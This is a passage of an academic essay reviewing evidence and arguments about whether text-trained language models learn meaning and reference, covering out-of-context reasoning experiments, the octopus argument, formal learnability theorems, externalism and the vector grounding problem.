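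Gurnee and Tegmark have some evidence that Llama 2 uses this information. They found a single unit in the 7-billion-parameter model whose activity rose with the release dates of artworks. When they gave the model a sentence that named a famous work and ended in "was written in 19", fixing the unit's activity at different values changed the decade the model predicted. Switching off one of the units sensitive to location made it harder for the model to predict "Europe" in a sentence about Mount Etna, and switching off another mostly disrupted descriptions of climate. The model evidently uses rough dates and regions, but none of these tasks requires it to know how far apart two places are.

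### Naming a city from its distances

A harder test uses a place that no text identifies. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with codes such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short questions and answers for each city. Each answer gave either the coded city's distance from another city or the compass direction between them.

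In principle, distances are enough to identify a city. One example puts City 50337 at 11,800 km from Santiago, and another puts it at 16,900 km from Sydney. Each distance defines a circle on the globe around the known city. The two circles cross at no more than two points, and the distance to a third city is usually enough to tell which is correct.

To make this harder, the researchers used comparison cities at least 2,000 km away, except for the coded cities themselves, so the model couldn't answer by naming a neighbour. They also added random errors of up to 200 km and rounded the distances, so that the figures wouldn't exactly match any the model might remember. Each training example contained only one comparison, and none named the hidden city.

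When asked to name the city, ten copies of GPT-3.5, each fine-tuned with different codes, were right 56% of the time on average. They could also combine the city's identity with other knowledge. When asked to choose a common local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4 did much better.

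The models also failed in revealing ways:

- When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities in the training data. It also had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The five cities in the main experiment were all large and famous because the researchers knew about this bias.
- Average error was 283 km for new cities more than 2,000 km away, but larger for closer ones, perhaps because the models had rarely had to produce short distances.
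- With up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt instead, and no written reasoning, GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline.

The last result suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the city during training, not while answering. Two explanations fit the errors. A model could locate the hidden city on something like a map and then pick a famous city nearby, or it could know roughly how far Paris is from many other cities and recognise that the distances fit.

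Later work suggests a simpler explanation. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports the same kind of generalisation after training only a single vector, which was added to the hidden states on the tokens of the city's code name, while the model's weights stayed fixed. The paper suggests that the model already has a representation of the hidden concept and that training only has to find it. If so, the model learned to connect "City 50337" to its existing representation of Paris, and learned no new geography from the distances. The result would still show that, in the original model, a state that gives the right distances also gives the right name and food.

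Researchers have since found similar effects with time. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a study in which training a model to use 19th-century bird names made it behave in general as if it were living in the 19th century. The model evidently connected the names with that period, although they did not state a date.

### What people blind from birth know about appearance

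People blind from birth also learn about colour mostly from what others say. Abdou and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Saysani and others, in which blind participants understood well which colours are similar. Xie and Alanwar (2026) write in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that blind and sighted people agree on most aspects of how animals look, but not on their colour.

Much of this evidence comes from the psychologist Marina Bedny's group. In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny asked blind and sighted adults to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed fairly well on everything but colour. Blind participants seemed to infer much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. If they had simply remembered descriptions, the disagreement about colour would be surprising, because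 colour was the easiest of these features for sighted people to put into words.

A later study by the group distinguished knowing an object's colour from understanding why it has that colour. Blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to have the same colour more often than two cars, and gave similar reasons. The blind participants seem to have learned more from language about why things have the colours they do than about which colours those are.

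Blind people are an imperfect comparison for language models. Xie and Alanwar report that a person has taken in 30 million to 400 million words by the age of 20, thousands of times fewer than a large language model reads. However, blind people can feel a cat's fur and the shape of a toy elephant, so what they know about size and texture is not evidence of what text alone can teach. Colour is a better comparison because touch and hearing reveal so little about it.

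### What images add

If text leaves out some of what people know through the senses, training on images should fill part of the gap. A 2025 study by Qihui Xu and colleagues compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings produced by language models. The models' ratings were closest to people's on properties that don't depend on the senses, such as how pleasant a word is. They were less close on sensory properties and least close on movement, such as how much a concept involves the hands or feet. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual properties.

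We would expect this pattern if text conveys relations between concepts better than it conveys bodily experience. The effect of images is harder to isolate, since commercial models with and without image training usually also differ in size and training text. In a preliminary check, Abdou and colleagues compared more closely matched models and found that VisualBERT, which uses BERT's design but also learns from captioned pictures, had about the same colour structure as the text-only models. The models were small by current standards, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from much more visual training.

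*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes another comparison, in which Du and colleagues asked people and two models to pick the odd one out from sets of objects. ChatGPT-3.5 worked only from text, while Google's Gemini Pro Vision could also take images. Across 1,854 objects, both models' choices yielded dimensions similar to those behind the human choices, including some perceptual ones such as a fine-grained pattern. Text evidently supports many judgments about objects that people might make by looking.

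### Do text and vision models converge?

A language model and a vision model trained separately can still represent the world in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that larger models are converging on the structure of reality. Their best-known evidence was that stronger language models had representations that more closely matched those of vision models.

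The usual test uses a set of captioned pictures. For each picture, researchers find the ten other pictures that are most similar to it in the vision model, then the ten captions that are most similar to its own caption in the language model. If three of those captions belong to pictures in the first group, the overlap is 0.3. As in the colour experiment, the test compares relations between items, so the two models' vectors can be completely different.

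The relations among words and the relations among images can overlap enough to match words with pictures. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which Schnaus and colleagues gave a program both sets of relations without telling it which word went with which kind of image. With ten categories, the program found up to 100% of the matches in a small test. A classifier built this way was 51.1% accurate on a standard collection of small photographs, where guessing would give 10%.

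Tests in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) support a weaker conclusion than the original hypothesis. The overlap between the two models' nearest neighbours fell as the set of pictures grew. In a small set, a beagle's ten nearest neighbours may just be the other dogs, but in a large one they may all be beagles, so the models have to match on finer details. They matched on broad categories almost as well as two models of the same kind, but less well on the order within a category. Longer captions improved the match only up to a point. The trend towards a closer match in stronger language models also levelled off in recent ones.

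How researchers measure agreement also affects the result, as with Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance matches, discussed earlier. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) criticises reporting only the best match among all pairs of layers, because this hides where the models agree. Captions are another source of error, because two people may mention different details of the same picture. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) found that correcting for this changed which language models appeared to match vision best. Unlike the other corrections, which lower scores, this one could raise them, since a model that is sensitive to wording may look less similar to a vision model than it is.

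The limited agreement may be partly due to how language models learn. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, studied a training method in which a model learns to predict its representation of one observation from another observation of the same scene. They proved that, under suitable conditions, two models trained this way on different kinds of data learn the same representation, except that one may be rotated relative to the other. A 109-million-parameter text model trained this way agreed with vision models more closely than any ordinary language model they tested, including some with up to 72 billion parameters. The method also needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction to reach the same agreement.

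So text contains more of the structure that vision models learn than ordinary language models recover from it. But the method depends on knowing which descriptions belong to the same scene, and ordinary text rarely provides that information.

Agreement between models also doesn't explain where the shared structure comes from. Ramidi and Scharp accept that much of it is real but reject the claim that it reveals the basic structure of reality. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so both kinds of model learn from what humans notice and consider worth recording. Whether a shared structure could help connect a model's words to the things they name is a separate question.

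## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

A text-only model may mirror the structure of a board, a map or a set of colours without learning what any word means. *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) makes the best-known argument for this view (Bender and Koller, 2020). Bender and Koller wrote about models like BERT and GPT-2, but they meant the argument to cover any system that learns only from form, the observable side of language, regardless of the amount of training text.

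### The argument in four steps

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things people want to get across by using those expressions.
2. Training on form supplies only the expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from only one of its two sides.
4. Therefore, a system trained only on form does not learn meaning.

In symbols, the first premise is:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. M is the subset of E × I containing the pairs in which the expression can convey the intent in the language. M pairs "door" with at least two intents, since someone with full hands may shout it to get help and a parent may point and say it to teach a child the word. Understanding an utterance means working out the intent from the expression, usually with help from the surroundings.

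A tiny language shows why the third premise is plausible. Suppose it has two expressions, "Door!" and "Water!", and two intents, to have a door opened and to get a drink. If each expression goes with at least one intent, there are nine possible relations between expressions and intents, and a list of the expressions is consistent with all nine.

### The octopus and the Java programs

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. A and B, two English speakers, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

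- **Small talk.** The octopus can probably keep this up, because messages about daily life mostly just have to fit together.
- **The coconut catapult.** A invents a catapult, sends detailed building instructions and asks what B thinks. The octopus cannot try out the design, because it doesn't know what "coconut" refers to. It can send vague praise, which A may accept, but only because A reads a meaning into it.
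- **The bear.** An angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks for advice. The octopus would have to solve a new problem about things it cannot identify, and Bender and Koller expect it to fail.

In a second thought experiment, a language model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, but sees no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. Researchers then ask it to run a program. In an English variant, a model trains on text and a separate set of unlabelled photos, then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call these tests "ridiculous" and unfair, and use that unfairness to show what is missing from the training data.

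The paper makes a claim of principle, that form alone cannot teach meaning, and a prediction, that a system trained on form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, points out that the prediction is supposed to follow from the principle, not the other way round. If the octopus failed with the bear, that would not prove the principle, because it might fail for some other reason. If it succeeded, Bender and Koller could still say that a harder test would expose it. Only a form-trained system that passed every possible test would refute them. (John Searle's Chinese room argument is different, because it grants the machine perfect behaviour and still denies that it understands.)

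Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, object that nobody has proved there is a situation in which the octopus must fail. They add that people sometimes fail such tests too, since B, for example, might know nothing about bears. According to Michael, Bender said during the conference discussion that it didn't really matter when the octopus could fool A, and that the story was meant to show what the octopus's input lacks.

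### Does meaning have to reach outside language?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise. They argue that a concept gets its meaning largely from its role among other concepts, a view philosophers call conceptual role theory. Their main example is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. People can recognise such things as stamps, even ones they have never considered before, because they know how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery. If people start paying in a new way, their concept of a stamp changes along with their concept of payment.

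They also list meaningful expressions that refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion". These examples count against a theory that equates meaning with reference, but Bender and Koller define meaning through intents, and a person can intend to say something about a perpetual motion machine even though none exists. The postage stamp example is a better objection because it suggests that relations between concepts help determine which intents a person can have.

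On this view, the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means but not other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. Similarly, people knew a good deal about water before they knew that it was H₂O. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one aspect of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others.

A network of relations between words may still need to connect to the world somewhere. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories that define a sentence's meaning by the inferences it supports require some interaction with the world, such as pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat". Otherwise, two networks with the same shape could be about different things, just as some colour words could trade places without changing any of the distances between them.

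Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, have a different complaint about the first premise. They accuse Bender and Koller of treating "meaning" and "understanding" as names for a single thing. Someone who understands "door" may be able to do any of the following:

- use the word correctly in sentences
- point to a door
- realise that a person who shouts "Door!" wants help
- open it

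People can have some of these abilities without the others. Sahlgren and Carlsson agree that a text-only model cannot recognise a door or open one, but they see no reason to deny that using the word correctly is a kind of understanding. They also argue that if understanding depends on grasping intents, a simple restaurant-booking program with a fixed list of intents would understand more than a language model that reads almost as well as a person, which seems absurd.

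Bender and Koller anticipated the complaint about definitions. They call theirs a working definition, as general as they could make it, and say that a definition of meaning that refers to nothing outside language would ignore the purpose of language, which is to convey intents. This choice is reasonable, but it limits their conclusion to one kind of meaning and leaves open how much of the other kinds a model can learn from text.

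Piantadosi and Hill hold that the meaning of a system's internal states depends on how those states relate to each other. Researchers therefore cannot determine it from the training data and have to examine the states themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes a similar position to Ellie Pavlick, who thinks that studies of models' representations should settle the matter, not thought experiments alone. Li and colleagues wrote their probing study of beakers and rooms to answer the argument with this kind of evidence.

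### Traces of the missing side

The third premise is true of a bare list of expressions, but a text also puts expressions in order. If "Door!" is often followed by "Thanks, these boxes are heavy", that order is evidence about the intent behind "Door!". Sahlgren and Carlsson argue more generally that if meanings affect what people write, a model can learn those effects from the writing.

Michael compares meaning to other hidden variables. Statisticians routinely infer unseen states from what those states produce. In the earlier coin example, an observer with enough sequences could work out that there are two coins and how often each lands heads, without seeing which coin is in use. The observer would get the right structure with arbitrary labels, and somebody would then have to connect the labels to the actual coins.

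To show how little that last step might require, Michael imagines that the octopus has learned where every colour word lies on scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out. It then comes ashore, and A shows it what the ends of each scale look like. It should now be able to pick out lavender, even if A never pointed to anything lavender. Michael concludes that it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land".

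The Java example has a similar weakness. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check a program's results, for example that a function returns 12 when its input is 5. Bender and Koller accept that a system could conceivably learn what Java means from such tests, but only if its developer has equipped it to identify and interpret them. Michael replies that the system needs no special equipment. When a model has read the function and reaches the place in the test for the expected result, the best way to predict the next token is to work out what the function returns.

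This exchange shows that the argument depends on what counts as form. Bender and Koller regard unit tests as partial grounding, which goes beyond form. But ordinary training text contains many unit tests, exam questions with answers, and programs printed with their output. If all of this goes beyond form, the second premise is false of real training data, and the argument applies only to text with such material removed. If it is form, the third premise is doubtful, because form carries a good deal of information about the other side.

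Bender and Koller also cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief contact with a Mandarin speaker but not from television. Children evidently need interaction with other people. However, television has pictures as well as speech, so these studies don't test learning from form alone. They also show only how children learn, and there may be other ways to learn.

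### What assertions can teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized the disagreement about unit tests in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. An assertion is a statement that two expressions have the same value. A programmer might write that x equals 3, and an English speaker might say, "This cat is the cat that Mary owns." People mostly assert what they believe, so a large body of text contains many clues to which expressions are equal.

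To find the most that such clues could teach, the researchers gave an imaginary learner far more information than any real text would. The learner may ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context. It must use the answers to build a representation of each expression, and then tell from the representations and the context whether two expressions are equal, without asking further questions.

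The first theorem covers strongly transparent languages, in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In simple arithmetic, for example, "2+6" is always 8. The learner goes through all possible strings, shortest first, checks whether each one equals the target, and represents the target by the first match. Both "2+6" and "4+4" first match "8", so they get the same representation. The search always ends, because in the worst case it reaches the target itself. A related proof covers other relations, such as entailment, where the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another.

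Most languages are not transparent. The value of x in a program depends on what the programmer set it to, and "she" refers to different people in different sentences. The second theorem shows that learning can be impossible in such languages. In its example, every program checks whether some number n is less than M. The value of n is written in the program, but M is a fixed number that the learner doesn't know, and it may be infinite.

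Suppose the learner asks whether "n < M" is true for n = 10, n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, and the answer is always yes. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,000,001. The learner has to represent the expression in the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong about one of them when n is 2,000,000. No finite number of questions is enough, because M could always be just above the largest n the learner has tried.

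The proof requires the learner to be right about numbers of any size, and Merrill and colleagues note that their definition allows no mistakes. If n could not exceed a million, about 20 questions would be enough to find M, because each one can halve the range of possible values. Without a limit on n, a person who had only the same answers would also fail. The theorem therefore shows that there is a fact that cannot be learned from assertions, but it doesn't show that people who learn from text and experience can always do better.

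Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder than code, though they do not claim to have proved anything about it. One reason is that the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on what is in front of the speaker. Another is that text comes from many people with different beliefs. If two expressions are asserted to be equal whenever at least one author thinks they are, even unlimited assertions may not determine which expressions are really equivalent.

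The positive theorem is also a weaker objection to Bender and Koller's argument than it appears, because the learner finds out that "2+6" and "8" are equivalent but not that either has anything to do with eight coconuts.

### Learning from what people don't bother to say

What people leave unsaid is also a clue to meaning, because they avoid saying things their listeners already know. Anyone who says "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I have a cat". *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) uses this habit to detect entailment from the probabilities of texts.

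The paper starts with speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose a third of speakers think John has no cat, a third think he has exactly one, and a third think he has two. Each text consists of two sentences chosen from "John has no cat", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats".

| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| two cats | a cat | 1/12 |
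| two cats | two cats | 1/12 |
| a cat | two cats | 1/12 |
| a cat | a cat | 5/12 |

Only a speaker who believes there are two cats can produce the first text, which has probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. After "two cats", a speaker is just as likely to say "a cat" as to repeat "two cats", so having two cats entails having a cat. After "a cat", a speaker is less likely to say "two cats" than to repeat "a cat", so having a cat does not entail having two. Someone could work this out from the probabilities without knowing what a cat is.

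Real people do not choose true sentences at random. The paper's main theorem is about speakers who try to be informative and brief, following principles proposed by the philosopher Paul Grice. For these speakers, sentence x entails sentence y exactly when:

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The symbol $ marks the end of a text. The right side compares the probability of saying y twice with the probability of saying it once and stopping. Repeating y conveys nothing new, so this ratio depends only on the effort of saying y. If the ratio is the same after x, then y adds nothing new to x either, which means that x entails y.

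The theorem assumes a model that has learned all these probabilities perfectly. Merrill and colleagues estimated that, for four-word sentences, a text of about 10¹⁰ sentences would be enough to learn them by counting, which is roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. For ten-word sentences, they estimated 10¹⁷. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but they doubted that existing models would do this accurately enough, because people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row and training does little to correct errors in p(yy).

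*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to six families of models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. The test detected entailment well above chance on four large collections of sentence pairs, and it tended to work better with models that predicted text better. But entailed sentences were more likely to follow, whereas the theorem predicts that they should be less likely. The pattern was similar when the researchers left out contradictory pairs. Only some special cases, such as sentences with "and" or "or", matched the theorem's prediction.

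The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. In books, news, reviews and other texts, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences examined followed from the five before them. By a rough estimate, speakers who avoided redundancy would produce such sentences at most about 0.005% of the time. Most of the examples repeated a point for emphasis, summarized earlier sentences or drew a conclusion from them, as when a reviewer complained at length about oysters and ended by saying they were disappointed.

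The models' probabilities evidently carry information about entailment, which the models could only have learned from text. This still falls short of extracting meaning from form alone, because the researchers needed sentence pairs that people had already labelled to discover that the test works backwards. Entailment is also a relation between sentences, so even a perfect test would not satisfy Bender and Koller's definition of meaning.

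### From GPT-2 to current models

To see how a real language model might do in the octopus's place, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the start of a story in which a man with some sticks asks a survivalist how to escape a bear. They printed the first five continuations. One suggested punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and another suggested strapping the sticks to the man's chest. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". Its answers were seven, six, ten and five, and one continuation gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any language model trained only on text.

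Michael thinks these tests were unfair to GPT-2 because it had learned to continue web pages, and a story about a bear doesn't have to contain good advice. When another researcher gave BERT the phrase "A robin is not a" to complete, its top choices were "robin" and "bird". A model may complete a sentence falsely because that completion is common after those words, whatever else the model has learned.

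The prediction about arithmetic soon failed. The blogger Gwern Branwen gave the prompts to GPT-3, which got the sums right and, after some changes to the prompt, gave reasonable advice about the bear. In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) also cites later work on addition and explains why the prediction was wrong. Many theories can fit the same observations, but a learner that prefers simple theories may find the one that describes the world behind the observations. For example, real addition is a simpler explanation of a million correct sums than a list of a million unrelated facts. Astronomers similarly worked out the motions of the planets without being able to touch them.

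The advice about the bear is weaker evidence, because GPT-3 had probably read something similar on the web, while the octopus was supposed to face a situation unlike any it had encountered. Sahlgren and Carlsson reply that an octopus tapping the transatlantic internet cable would have read about bears too. That is a fair description of a language model, but if the octopus has already read about bears, the bear is a poor test of whether it can deal with something new.

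Current models answer the sum correctly, give sensible advice about bears and help people with many practical problems. They can also write Java programs, run them and correct the mistakes. If the paper had only predicted how such systems would behave, it would now look wrong.

But these successes do not refute the claim that text alone cannot teach meaning, because current models learn from more than text. Many train on images with captions. Developers also train them on people's judgments of which answers are helpful, which give some evidence of whether an answer served its purpose. Some train on the results of running code, which the Java example left out. Bender and Koller named photos and signals of success in conversation as ways to go beyond form. Their argument therefore cannot show that current models have failed to learn meaning, either. GPT-3 is the fairer test because it learned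 only from text.

### How much can a small amount of grounding add?

Bender and Koller also respond to some colleagues' suggestion that a system could learn meaning if it read enough text. They argue that the amount makes no difference, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a system that lacks understanding in their sense need not rely on memorising, since Othello-GPT handled unfamiliar games with the help of an internal representation of the board.

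Another objection was based on systems that could translate between two languages after being trained on text in each one separately, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller admit that such systems would seem to contradict their conclusion if they became as accurate as systems trained on translated examples. But they suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. That would be consistent with their principle, but it also shows how hard it is to find a success with text that would count against it.

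Bender and Koller write that BERT has probably learned "something about meaning", a useful but incomplete reflection of it. In the conference discussion that Michael describes, Bender went further and said that the patterns in language contain a lot of information, so a system with a "toe hold" in the world could in principle learn a lot from them. Koller still maintained that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose a system that had learned only from form.

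If some connection between words and the world is enough for a model to learn meaning, the disagreement is largely about how extensive that connection must be. In Patel and Pavlick's colour experiment, GPT-3 could name some colours from other regions of colour space after seeing about 60 pairs of names and colour codes. But the codes were also text, so GPT-3 had connected its colour words to a system of numbers, not to anything it could see.

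## Whether words can refer to things the speaker has never met

People also talk about things they have never had contact with. Someone can mention the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, who died in 1932, or the Andromeda galaxy after only reading about them. If the person gets Peano's work wrong, the statement is false, but it is still about Peano. A language model has only read about the world, but that alone does not show that its words refer to nothing.

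### Acquaintance, description and history

In 1911, Bertrand Russell distinguished knowledge by acquaintance from knowledge by description. People are acquainted with whatever they are directly aware of, such as a patch of colour in front of them. They know most other things only as whatever fits some description. For Russell, an ordinary name like "Peano" is short for a description and refers to whoever fits it, but speakers must be acquainted with everything the description is built from. A text-only model could have the description but apparently has none of the acquaintance it requires.

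In lectures in 1970, Saul Kripke argued that the description in a speaker's mind can fit the wrong person. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give a version of the argument in which Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke's "Peano" meant whoever proved this, he would be saying something true about Gödel when he repeated the sentence. But he is saying something false about Peano, although he knows nothing that would distinguish the two men.

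Kripke proposed instead that names refer through a chain of use. Someone names a person, and others pick up the name and pass it on. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because the chain behind it leads back to him, whatever Luke believes.

Hilary Putnam extended this idea to words for kinds of things. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that looks exactly like Earth, but where the clear liquid in rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, speakers on the two planets could have had the same beliefs and experiences. Yet Putnam argued that "water" already referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Otherwise, chemists would have changed the meaning of "water" when they learned its composition, but they seem to have discovered something about the liquid people had been calling "water" all along. If Putnam is right, what is in a speaker's head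 does not determine what the speaker's words refer to. Philosophers call this view externalism.

Putnam also pointed out that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. When such a person points at an elm and calls it a beech, the statement is false, so "beech" still refers to beeches. Putnam's explanation was that ordinary speakers defer to experts on what the word refers to.

### Can a language model inherit reference?

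Mandelkern and Linzen apply externalism to language models. Their argument has three premises:

1. The words in the training text refer, because their history of use leads back to things in the world.
2. A speaker can inherit a word's reference by joining a community that uses it, without experience of the thing or accurate beliefs about it.
3. A language model belongs to such a community in the sense that matters.

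If all three premises are true, the model's words refer. The first premise addresses the objection that a model receives only form, because the model's input has a history even if the model cannot trace it. Luke cannot trace the history of "Peano" either. His case also supports the second premise. Mandelkern and Linzen leave the third open, though they find it somewhat plausible at first glance because models use language in fairly normal ways.

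They adapt another example from Putnam to examine what the third premise requires. Ants at a picnic happen to leave tracks in the shape of Luke's sentence. The tracks don't refer to Peano, because no earlier use of the name influenced them. A language model, by contrast, would probably not produce the name if nobody had written about Peano. But the same is true of a photocopier. Its copies refer because an author wrote the original, whereas a model often produces sentences that nobody wrote before. Causal contact with earlier uses therefore separates the model from the ants, but it does not show that the model is itself using the name.

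The missing ingredient may be an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the view that a word refers to whatever the speaker intends it to, if that means whatever fits the speaker's beliefs. Luke intends "Peano" to refer to whoever proved arithmetic incomplete. That was Gödel, but Luke's word still refers to Peano. They find a weaker requirement more plausible, that a speaker must intend, at least implicitly, to use the word for whatever the community uses it for. Small children meet this condition even though they can't explain what reference is, but ants don't. Whether language models meet it depends partly on whether intentions require consciousness or goals of one's own.

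This is the weakest point in the argument. Training makes a model's use of "Peano" conform to other people's use, but conforming is not the same as intending to conform. Evidence that the model defers to experts might help show that intention. Someone who calls an elm a beech will normally accept correction from a botanist. A chatbot that accepts the same correction may be deferring to an expert, or it may just be agreeing with the user. It would be more convincing if the chatbot changed its answer for reliable sources but not for unreliable ones.

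Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. Izzy learns to send sensible messages, including one that mentions Peano, and most people would probably accept that this message is about him. This is a good argument against the view that reference requires sensory contact with the world. It does little to support the third premise, though, because Izzy is human and we readily assume that Izzy has intentions.

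A model also learns from many communities at once. "Robin" refers to one species in Britain and another in North America, so without further context it may be unclear which bird a model's "robin" refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that this could make a model's reference indeterminate, but add that the same is true of people on a smaller scale.

Some philosophers try to do without the third premise. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* proposes that a model's words can refer even if the model is not part of a speech community, because the words causally depend on the training text being intelligible.

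### The internalist reply

Internalists hold that what is in a speaker's head determines meaning, or at least the part of it that matters for understanding. They can answer Kripke by changing the description. Luke may think of Peano as "the person called Peano by the people I got this name from", which fits Peano and not Gödel. The chain of use then matters only because Luke's own description mentions it. This is a demanding requirement for a language model, which would have to represent the sources of its words.

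In reply to Putnam, David Chalmers and others divide meaning into two parts. Speakers on Earth and Twin Earth both drink what they call "water" when they are thirsty, and something they share explains this. We can treat the shared part as a function from a speaker's surroundings to a referent:

water(Earth) = H₂O

water(Twin Earth) = XYZ

An internalist can therefore agree with Putnam about reference and still say that both speakers understand the word the same way. A model could learn much of this function from text, for example that water is the clear liquid in rivers and lakes. Whether it would then understand "clear" and "liquid" is again Russell's question about acquaintance.

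Noam Chomsky doubted that chemistry settles what "water" refers to. Dipping a tea bag into a cup of tap water makes tea, but if a waterworks added tea to the reservoir as a purifier, the same mixture from the tap would still count as water. What "water" refers to seems to depend on people's purposes as well as the liquid's composition.

### From symbols to vectors

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols inside a machine could mean something to the machine itself and not just to the people who interpret them, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find each word defined only by other Chinese words, with nothing to connect them to the things they refer to. Harnad proposed connecting some symbols to what the senses detect and building the rest from those. Someone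 who can recognise horses and stripes could then recognise a zebra from the description "a horse with stripes".

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the same question about language models, which work with vectors instead of discrete symbols. They found that researchers used "grounding" in five senses:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
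| Referential | a representation and the thing it stands for | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | a word and representations of perceptions or movements | "football" and kicking |
| Relational | a word and other words | "bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | two speakers' interpretations | asking someone to rephrase a remark |
| Epistemic | a word and a store of knowledge | a medical program looking up a disease |

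They consider referential grounding central because the other four kinds only connect representations to other representations. If a model connects "dog" to a stored picture of a dog, we still need to explain what makes the picture represent dogs. They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences those words allow. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, considers the problem unsolved but agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind.

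Harnad's defenders could object that the senses do connect representations to the world, since light from a real dog strikes the eye. But this is a causal connection between a representation and a dog, so it already counts as a step towards referential grounding. The disagreement is then about whether that connection must come through the system's own senses.

### How training could give a state a function

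Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have the function of carrying that information. They argue that language models can meet the first condition indirectly, because people's experience of the world shapes what they write. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend on what others have said and written.

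For the second condition, they rely on teleosemantics, which ties content to function. A language model's immediate function is to predict tokens, which involves only text, but they argue that training can also give its states functions that involve the world.

Their main example is training on human preferences. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one. When the question is what the capital of Australia is, they choose "Canberra" over "Sydney" because Canberra is the capital. Training then strengthens whatever internal states help the model give the better answer. Those states acquire the function of tracking facts, and they misrepresent the world when they lead the model to say "Sydney".

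They are more cautious about training on text prediction alone. There are far more possible descriptions of the world than states being described, so tracking the state can be more efficient than memorising the descriptions. Their clearest example is Othello-GPT, which represents the board although it saw only moves. With ordinary text, they expect models to track states only in limited areas, where prediction provides the right kind of learning signal.

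### Objections to the appeal to function

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a fairly minor stage of training should determine whether a model means anything, since the model is already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is a separate issue, because simple organisms can have meaningful internal states and complex systems can lack them.

A harder problem is that judges reward what they believe to be true. If they all share a misconception, training strengthens the states that reproduce it. Those states may therefore have the function of tracking the judges' beliefs rather than the facts. Training a model on whether its programs run avoids part of this problem, because success depends on what the computer does, but it covers only a small part of what models write about.

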